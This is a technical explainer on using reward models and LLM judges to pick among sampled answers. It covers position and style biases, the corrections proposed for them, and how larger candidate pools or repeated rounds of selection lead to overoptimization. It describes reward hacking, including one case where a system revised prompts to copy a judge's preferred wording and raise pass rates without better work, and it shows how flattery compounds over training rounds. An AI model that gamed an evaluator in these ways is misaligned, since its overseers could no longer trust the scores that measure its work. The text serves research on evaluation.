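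If a judge model gives only a verdict, there is no score gap to average, but a developer can run it twice, once in each order, and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the developer can instead average the probability it assigns to each answer across the two orders, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did.

They also found that position bias can be strong when the answers are similar. Two judge models compared answers from a small language model with answers from lightly retrained versions of it. One judge picked the same answer in both orders on only 22 to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8 to 12%. Choosing at random would give the same answer in both orders half the time, so position must have decided most of these verdicts. Two samples from one generator can be just as similar, so running a judge in only one order is risky.

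### When rewording the prompt changes the winner

Users ask for the same thing in different words, and the wording shouldn't change which answer is better. *RMGAP* tests this with 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles. Language models wrote the answers, then a prompt to suit each one, and then two paraphrases of each prompt. In one set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop.

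The benchmark first measures whether reward models consider what the prompt asks for. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the same two answers the same way under both of their prompts, so it would be right exactly half the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pair accuracy of the 24 systems tested, at 70.0%, but still picked the less suitable answer in three out of ten comparisons.

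The model ranked all four answers in the same order across the three wordings only 58% of the time. The order of two answers must stay the same more often, because four answers form six pairs and reversing any one pair changes the ranking. If each changed ranking involved just one reversed pair, 7% of pairs would change order (42% divided by six). This is the minimum, and the true figure is probably higher.

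Language models prompted to rank all four answers at once were much less stable. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, nearly matched the Skywork model's pair accuracy at 69.8%, but only 16% of its full rankings stayed the same after rewording. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was below 2%. The problem is probably less severe for best-of-two, since choosing between two answers is easier than ordering four at once.

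Across seven reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that rewording accounted for only 1 to 5% of the variation in scores. But much of the total variation is between prompts, so even a relatively small change from rewording can be larger than the gap between two similar answers to the same prompt.

Developers can check for this without generating new answers by scoring the same two answers under two paraphrases of the question, which takes four more passes through a single-answer reward model. If the winner changes, the gap was too small to rely on. Averaging the gap over all three wordings should give a steadier choice, although *RMGAP* doesn't test this. A stable winner may still be wrong. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" could beat "Melbourne" under every wording, even though both are incorrect.

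## Can the style bias be removed from the reward model?

Developers can greatly reduce the style bias, but most corrections make the reward model less accurate on pairs where the more elaborate answer is the right one. The exception is better training data, which has improved accuracy both on those pairs and on pairs where the plainer answer is right.

RM-Bench measures the two kinds separately. On its easy split the correct answer is the more elaborate one, and on its hard split the wrong answer is. Let e be the share of mixed pairs in which the correct answer is the more elaborate. If a generator's answers differ in style as much as the benchmark's do, then

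pair accuracy = e × easy accuracy + (1 − e) × hard accuracy

A reward model that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on the hard split and 0% on the easy one. With e at one half, its overall accuracy would be 50%, no better than a coin flip, so higher accuracy on the hard split isn't enough to show that a correction helps.

### More accurate labels

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models have the best hard-split results, and their developers did nothing aimed specifically at style. They started with 40 million public preference pairs and tried to make the labels more accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a first stage of eight rounds, which produced about a million pairs:

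1. People label a small set of pairs. They must use a search engine to check facts, and they have a language model run any code.
2. The developers train a reward model and look for human-labelled pairs that it gets wrong.
3. Software retrieves up to eight unverified pairs that resemble each mistake.
4. Language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The results join the training data for the next round.

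The second stage is automated. A pair is kept if the best reward model so far ranks the two answers the same way as the existing label; otherwise, language models judge the pair. A further filter uses another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. After this filtering, 26 million pairs remained.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced no improvement over the starting model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human labelling raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for labels from annotators with the full instructions and tools. These results fit the earlier explanation that a reward model relies on length when it can't learn much about correctness.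 It can learn more about correctness from the labels of people who have checked the facts.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version beat the 2024 Skywork model of the same size on both the easy and the hard split. Smaller models benefited less from the same data. The Llama versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached only 57.8% and 67.8% on the hard split.

### Pairs that separate style from substance

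It takes less work to add artificial pairs in which style can't predict the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made such pairs in *RRM* by borrowing answers from other prompts. Suppose one training pair answers the question about the blue sky and another explains how to bake bread. Under the sky prompt, either sky answer should beat either bread answer, and the two bread answers should tie. Borrowing from two other prompts gives 14 extra comparisons for each prompt, eight with a winner and six ties. If people chose a long bread answer over a short one, the reward model is also trained on those two answers as a tie under the sky prompt, which weakens the link between length and winning.

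With this data, the RewardBench accuracy of a pair model based on Gemma 2 9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that the extra pairs completely remove the effect of style on the learned preference. That seems too strong, because the original pairs are still in the training data, along with any preference for longer answers they contain. A network could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off-topic, which wouldn't help in best-of-two, where both answers are normally on-topic.

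Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by changing the substance of on-topic answers. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of those qualities, while changing as little else as possible.
3. The better version gets the label "chosen".
4. Both original and rewritten pairs also appear under an unrelated question, labelled as ties.
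5. Of these new pairs, training uses only those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

For the sky question, a degraded answer might say that air scatters long wavelengths more than short ones. It would be as long as the original and sound as confident, so only the physics could explain the label. Ties work as they did in WebGPT's training, so the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when there is a gap of 2 between the two scores in either direction.

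The following RewardBench results are for single-answer reward models based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Training | Average | Harder chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome has the best average but does worse than RRM on the harder chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also tried pairs that change only the style, by paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions a tie. This worked less well on RewardBench than using the unrelated questions. One problem is that a paraphrase can accidentally change the substance, which makes the tie label wrong.

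GPT-4 also compared the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward model picked from the same pools. With four answers in the pool, Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons, lost 14% and tied 58%. With 32, it won 45%, lost 22% and tied 33%. Leaving out ties, Crome won about two thirds of the time at both sizes. Ties were more common in the smaller pools, probably because the two models often picked the same answer. With only two answers to choose from, most users would see no difference between the models' picks.

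### Reweighting the training pairs

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, using 74,508 public preference pairs:

1. Train the reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Make many slightly different versions of it by adding random noise to its weights, while keeping it close to the original and its training loss low.
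3. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard splits of RM-Bench.
4. Estimate the effect of giving each training pair more weight.
5. Calculate new weights that should raise the loss on the easy split and lower it on the normal and hard splits.
6. Train the reward model again with those weights.

The estimate in the fourth step is a covariance:

effect on a split's loss = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

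If the versions that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on the hard split, the effect is negative, meaning more weight on the pair should lower the hard-split loss. The calculation gave about 5% of pairs a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The results varied widely by subject:

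| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Programming | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

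In chat, the correction made easy and hard accuracy almost equal, as intended, and raised their average from 60.2% to 65.7%. In programming, where the model can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even when their styles match, the correction had no effect.

The reweighting did the most damage on safety prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer. For these prompts, the correct response is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter. Wang and colleagues traced the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred an answer more than twice as long as the refusal. The reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. When the researchers set those weights back to 1, the drop in easy accuracy on the safety prompts shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on the hard split remained.

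Setting separate targets for each subject gave a smaller gain on the hard split (10.2 points) and a smaller loss on the easy one (5.6), but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because RM-Bench supplied both the targets for the correction and the test of it.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, but developers can reuse the weights for related models. The simpler version's weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

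### A separate score for length

An early attempt to build the correction into the network was ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, designed for reinforcement learning. ODIN replaces the usual single output layer with two, one for quality and one for length, and training fits the sum of their scores to people's choices. An extra term in the loss pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to:

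extra loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

After training, the developer discards the length score. Suppose a short answer scores 1.5 for quality and 0.2 for length, and a long one scores 1.1 and 0.9. The long answer has the higher total, 2.0 to 1.7, but the short one wins because only the quality score now counts.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty per token from an ordinary reward model's score. This helped in the reinforcement learning experiments, but less than ODIN did.

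ODIN measures the correlation between length and the quality score over a training batch, which mixes answers to many prompts. Even if that correlation is zero, length can still influence a best-of-two choice between answers to the same prompt. ODIN also corrects only for length, so a preference for bold text or flattery can remain in the quality score.

### Editing a finished model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained, and retraining it may be too expensive. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) correct such a model as it scores answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning; one, for example, is active on the asterisks that mark bold text.

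To find the features that respond to formatting, the researchers had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove only the markup. They picked the ten features whose activity rose most strongly and consistently with Markdown. During scoring, SteerRM sets those features to zero and rebuilds the internal vectors from the remaining features. Across six reward models, hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, while easy accuracy fell by 5.1 points and normal accuracy by 1.0.

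Subtracting the average difference between the internal vectors of formatted and plain answers made the 2024 Skywork model strongly favour plain answers and lose most of its ability to judge content. Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% and normal accuracy dropped to 54.0%.

BiasReducer, whose tests of unedited reward models came up earlier, changes only the final output layer. The score is the product of the network's internal vector h and a list of weights w, plus a constant. Liu, Miao and colleagues edit w in four steps:

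1. Train a detector for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user). For length, the detector learns from word counts and from answers that a language model has lengthened or shortened.
2. For each attribute, find the direction C in which the internal vector tends to move when the detector's output rises.
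3. Subtract part of that direction from the weights, with λ setting how much:

   new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

4. Choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

In a made-up example with two-number vectors, let w = (3, 1) and let the direction for length be C = (1, 1). A short correct answer has h = (2, 0) and scores 6. A longer wrong one has h = (1.5, 2) and scores 6.5, so best-of-two keeps the wrong answer. Since w·C = 4 and C·C = 2, setting λ to 0.5 gives new weights of (2, 0). The short answer now scores 4 and the long one 3, so best-of-two keeps the correct answer. At λ = 1, the edited score would no longer correlate with the length detector.

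For a new set of prompts, BiasReducer chooses up to four edits by checking which attributes the scores depend on most and which edits change the scores most. It needs the answers and their scores but no labels. In one test, it selected the same top attribute from 100 pairs as from the full set 89% of the time.

To test the edits on real votes, Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from a public set of about 140,000 human votes on chatbot answers. They kept 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model picked the preferred answer, before and after editing:

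| Reward model | Arena-StyleConflict | RM-Bench, hard split |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3 → 56.1 | 44.6 → 55.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9 → 39.7 | 60.0 → 66.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1 → 45.2 | 50.9 → 63.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2 → 43.6 | 48.9 → 54.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7 → 69.6 | 58.3 → 63.9 |
| Average | 32.8 → 50.8 | 52.5 → 60.8 |

Careful data curation doesn't always prevent style bias in a small model. The model in the second row was trained on the 26 million curated pairs, yet it chose the longer answer in 77% of these conflicts. Further training with RRM's artificial pairs helped less than editing did, adding 4.8 points on average on Arena-StyleConflict and 4.2 on the hard split.

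These gains are hard to interpret because people preferred the shorter answer in every Arena-StyleConflict pair, so a program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The hard split has the same weakness, and the study didn't test the easy one. The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but it also seems to reduce the gains. With λ fixed at 1 and no limit, a single edit raised GRM-Llama3.1-8B's hard accuracy by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 under the limit.

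The best-of-n results are more directly relevant. Two generators wrote pools of answers, and RM-Mistral-7B, the model with the largest gain on Arena-StyleConflict, picked one from each pool before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of each pick out of ten and judged whether it was unnecessarily wordy:

| Generator | Candidates | Quality | Unnecessarily wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
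| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% |

The picks became clearly less wordy, but their average quality rose by less than a tenth of a point. Answers from one generator probably differ less in style than the pairs in Arena-StyleConflict, so the edit has fewer mistakes to fix.

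### When a correction is worth its cost

A correction pays off if it gains more on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate than it loses on the others. Setting the two equal in the formula for pair accuracy gives the value of e at which the correction stops helping:

break-even e = gain on hard split / (gain on hard split + loss on easy split)

| Correction | Easy | Hard | Average of the two | Break-even e |
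|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, simple targets | −14.0 | +14.2 | +0.1 | 50% |
| Reweighting, targets by subject | −5.6 | +10.2 | +2.3 | 65% |
| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | +7.3 | +1.1 | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | +8.0 | +39.9 | +24.0 | None |

If the more elaborate answer is correct half the time, the simple reweighting barely improves best-of-two selection, despite its 14-point gain on the hard split. The gain in chat and the loss on safety prompts roughly cancel out. A correction that removed only the style bias would bring both splits to the normal accuracy of 70.6%, an average gain of 5.6 points.

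When a generator's two answers have much the same style, normal accuracy better indicates how well the reward model will choose between them. The simple reweighting and SteerRM both lower normal accuracy slightly, so they may make these choices slightly worse. The better data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 raised normal accuracy by 20 points.

Some requests also need long or structured answers, such as a detailed guide or a comparison in a table. BiasReducer chooses its edits for a whole set of prompts, so a request for a full guide gets the same edit as a request for one sentence. Formatting can also signal clarity. Sun, Yu and colleagues found formatting features in the Skywork reward model and switched the same features off in another reward model, Tulu. Tulu's hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its normal accuracy fell by 10 points. They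 suggest that Tulu may have been using those features to judge clarity and structure.

Corrections that target particular attributes also leave other attributes uncorrected. BiasReducer's seven attributes don't include jargon or vagueness, the two features for which Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. Crome and RRM have the advantage of not requiring a list of biases, but it is hard to show that they have removed a bias nobody has thought to test for.

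Developers can test a correction by repeating the earlier check on their own mixed pairs, comparing pairs where the correct answer is longer with pairs where it is shorter. In the earlier example, the reward model got 62 of 75 right when the correct answer was longer and 34 of 75 when it was shorter. Suppose a correction changes these counts to 53 and 42. The gap shrinks from 28 pairs to 11, but the total falls from 96 to 95, so best-of-two would return one more wrong answer.

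## Does drawing more than two candidates help or harm?

Drawing more candidates usually helps up to a point, but with a weak reward model the best number can be two or even one. Best-of-two works if the reward model ranks ordinary answers correctly on average. Choosing from hundreds works only if the highest-scoring answers are good, and a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still give its highest scores to bad answers.

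### Why large pools depend on the highest scores

Imagine ranking every answer the generator might write to a prompt by its score, from position u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u. All n candidates fall below position u with probability u^n, so the top-scoring one lands at u with density n × u^(n−1). The average quality of the chosen answer is therefore

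quality with n candidates = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to study when larger pools fail. With two candidates, an answer's weight is 2u, or twice its percentile, so the whole ranking matters. With 64, the top tenth of the scores gets 99.9% of the weight.

Take a made-up reward model whose low-scoring half of answers is correct 40% of the time and whose high-scoring half is correct 60% of the time, except that the top 1% are all wrong:

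| Candidates | Weight on the top 1% of scores | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 2 | 2% | 54% |
| 4 | 4% | 56% |
| 16 | 15% | 51% |
| 64 | 47% | 32% |
| 256 | 92% | 5% |

If the top 1% were as good as the rest of the upper half, best-of-two would improve by only 1.2 points but best-of-64 would improve by 28, so a test on ordinary pairs could easily miss the problem.

An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the best one so far, which is usually near position n/(n + 1). Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of quality against n can't have more turning points than Q has. So if quality rises with score and then falls near the top, a developer can stop at the first n where an extra candidate no longer helps.

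### Overoptimization

The classic measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used "overoptimization" to mean selecting so hard on a score that true quality falls. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by the large model. They then selected answers with a small model and scored those answers with the large one.

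For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator's usual answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose the peak comes at 1,000 candidates, where d is about 2.43, compared with 0.44 for two candidates. At the peak, the β term cancels half of the gain that α alone would give, but with two candidates it cancels 9%. Best-of-two therefore achieves a third of the peak gain while generating 2 answers instead of 1,000.

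Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. Their judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and they trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. With pools of up to 8,192 answers, the peak gain grew roughly with

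√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling it would mean going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slowness of the growth is better established than its exact form. The theory behind the rule also suggests that the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to M, so ten times the data would support a pool about ten times as large.

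### When wrong answers have more variable scores

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves. Correct answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, perhaps because a few wrong answers are very convincing. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly

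mean + standard deviation × √(2 log n)

The mean matters most in a small pool, but the standard deviation counts for more as n grows. Setting the two maximums equal gives the pool size at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp(gap in means² / (2 × difference in standard deviations²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is exp(2), or about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3 instead, n* is about 260. If the standard deviations are equal, the expected score of the top wrong answer stays below that of the top correct answer, however many candidates are drawn.

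The formula gives a rough scale rather than the best pool size. Take correct answers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a generator that is right half the time. Calculating the success rates numerically gives:

| Candidates | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
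| 256 | 35% |

The best pool size is 5, although n* is about 7. By 64 candidates, selection does no better than taking a single answer.

The opposite can also happen. If wrong answers have a higher mean reward score but correct answers' scores vary more, best-of-two does worse than a single answer, while a large enough pool does better. So a result with two candidates, good or bad, doesn't guarantee a similar result with 64.

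Gui and colleagues show that drawing more candidates never hurts if a reward model's errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for good and bad answers. If extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer as the pool grows. If the errors are largest for bad answers, quality can fall below that of a random answer. In one simulation of this case, large pools lowered quality even though the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

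### How often larger pools hurt in practice

Declines were rare in the pools that Gui and colleagues examined. They took public sets of 32 answers per prompt and tested 13 reward models on five tasks, 65 combinations in all. In six combinations, the answers in the top eighth of the scores were correct less often than the generator's average. All six were on programming problems. The drop in accuracy was clear for four of the reward models:

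| Reward model | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost from there to 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear rise followed by a fall. The other three gained nothing from a second candidate, so they ranked candidates poorly from the start.

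A test with 32 candidates can miss problems that matter in larger pools. A defect in the top 0.1% of the scores changes accuracy by at most about 3 points with 32 candidates, but it would affect most choices among 1,000. Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on pools of 256 answers to maths problems. None showed a clear decline when it scored the question and answer together. One, Tulu, lost 6 points between 4 and 256 candidates when it was given only the answers. That decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and masked the question, so the unusual input format may have caused it.

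Small reward models choosing from very large pools fail more often. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K's school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

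In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew up to 8,192 candidates from another small generator, Phi-3-Mini. Choosing with the OASST reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while choosing with the larger ArmoRM raised it by 13.1%. Even thousands of candidates can therefore help when the reward model is better.

### Is best-of-n the best way to use a pool?

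Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be worse than other methods even with the ideal n, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is close to optimal. The results are compatible because the two teams set different goals and measure the reward model's error differently:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Highest average true quality | Highest win rate |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared difference between score and true quality | How often it orders two ordinary answers wrongly |
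| Best-of-n with the ideal n | Can be much worse than the best method | Optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Overoptimizes | Overoptimizes |

Huang and colleagues call the typical size of the reward model's error ε. The best possible method loses an amount proportional to ε compared with an ideal chooser, but best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the losses are about 0.01 and 0.05, ignoring constants. Best-of-n can lose more because the number of candidates has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid answers with badly overestimated scores.

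The difference between the two results comes from rare answers whose true quality is far from their score. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a hundred times as valuable as the rest, but the reward model doesn't score it any higher. The average quality could be much lower than it should be, but the win rate hardly changes, because a win counts the same whether the answer is slightly better or a hundred times better. Huang and colleagues' proof depends on such cases, which have almost no effect when only the order of the answers counts.

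Win rate is a suitable goal for chat, but average quality makes more sense for tasks where a few answers could do far more good or harm than the others.

Under both theories, best-of-n is close to optimal on right-or-wrong tasks if n is chosen well. An ideal chooser would return only correct answers and make each of them more likely by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Rare correct answers therefore need no larger boost than common ones. Huang and colleagues tested their method mainly on such tasks, and many of its advantages over best-of-n were too small to be statistically clear.

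The dispute matters little for best-of-two. In both theories, the limit on the harm from the reward model's errors grows with the number of candidates, n. It is proportional to n for win rate and to √n for average quality, so going from 2 candidates to 64 multiplies the limit by 32 for win rate and by almost 6 for average quality.

### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on the number of candidates for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. On the six programming combinations with bad top scores, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.9 points.

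A measure of the quality of the top-scoring answers predicted where a limit would help with an AUROC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.97. A developer who has already measured pair accuracy on the generator's own answers therefore needs little else to predict where a limit will help. The spread of the scores alone predicted this poorly.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to set a limit on the number of candidates, n*, without labels. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores for a prompt, assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and calculates n* from the fitted curves. The assumption fails on problems where wrong answers have the higher mean score.

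### Softer and more cautious selection

Soft selection sometimes keeps a candidate other than the top-scoring one. The usual version picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β is now a setting that controls how strongly the choice follows the scores. With two candidates this becomes

P(keep A) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

The two sky answers' scores differ by 0.8, so the higher-scoring answer is kept 69% of the time when β = 1 and 96% of the time when β = 4.

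Softening the choice, which means sometimes taking the lower-scoring answer, is usually a mistake with only two candidates. If the reward model is right more than half the time at a given score gap, always taking the higher-scoring answer is better. Softening also affects the choice least when the score gap is large, so it does little to stop an answer with a hugely inflated score from winning.

A soft selection method makes more sense in a large pool, where the top score is more likely to be an overestimate and the next few candidates may be just as good. On the six programming combinations, a soft method based on ranks gained 9.2 points over best-of-32, the same gain as limiting n, the number of candidates.

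The right amount of softening is hard to know in advance. In robot experiments by Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), a controller proposed 75 movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. The best soft setting used a different β for each kind of error. It raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely by 4.3 to 4.4 points for two kinds of error and by only 1.3 points for a third.

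Another approach makes it easier to adjust how strongly to select for high reward-model scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates, and HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing that strength.

Sriraman and Block suggest picking at random from the top-scoring part of the pool. For example, software could draw 64 answers and return a random one from the top 32. However large the pool, picking from its top half at most doubles any answer's probability, as best-of-two does. With a perfect reward model, this method would beat an ordinary answer about 75% of the time, compared with 67% for best-of-two. But it needs 64 generations, while best-of-four with a perfect reward model would win 80% of the time with only four.

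Pessimistic selection instead lowers the scores of answers that the reward model may be judging badly. Taking the lowest score from several reward models is one way to do this. Yu and colleagues use a single reward model and a small second network, which learns to predict the reward model's internal vectors on the generator's typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty:

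cautious score = score − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.2 and their penalties are 1.0 and 0.1, the second wins, 1.1 to 1.0. Unlike soft selection, a penalty can correct a choice between two candidates, but it can also make a good answer lose for being unusual.

The table shows the peak accuracy and the accuracy with 512 candidates, in percent:

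| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, the only test whose training problems Yu and colleagues used for the second network. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better. OASST is a small reward model, so a stronger one might add useful information on those two tests.

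Huang and colleagues' method is also pessimistic, but it limits how far the chosen answers can depart from the generator's usual ones. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so an extreme score has less influence than under the exponential rule. With OASST and 8,192 candidates, it produced a 0.9% gain on GSM8K instead of the 5.6% loss, though the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. With ArmoRM, ordinary best-of-n did slightly better.

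### Repeated rounds of best-of-two in training

A developer can overoptimize without ever drawing more than two candidates, by repeatedly training the generator on the answers that the reward model chose. Suppose the generator learns to reproduce the chosen answers exactly. One round then has the same effect as best-of-two. In the second round, each candidate is already like the better of two original answers, so the winner is like the best of four. With an unchanged reward model,

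k rounds of best-of-two = best-of-n with n = 2^k

Six rounds are equivalent to best-of-64, and ten to best-of-1,024. Real training copies the chosen answers only approximately, so the effect should be weaker, but the direction is the same.

Small biases build up in the same way. Suppose half of the generator's answers flatter the user, and the reward model picks the flattering answer in 60% of pairs that contain exactly one. If x is the share of flattering answers, each round changes it to

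new x = x + x(1 − x)(2 × 0.6 − 1)

The earlier formula for the gain in correct answers also applies to flattery. The share of flattering answers rises to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten. With the same bias, a single use of best-of-two adds only five points.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the same build-up can happen without changing a model's weights. In one system, software repeatedly revised a prompt to get better verdicts from a judge model. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

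Reinforcement learning also starts each update from the model that the previous update produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on KL divergence from the original generator, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. But equal divergences may not be comparable across the two methods, and in their experiments reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-n.

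DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model, can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this in win rates judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

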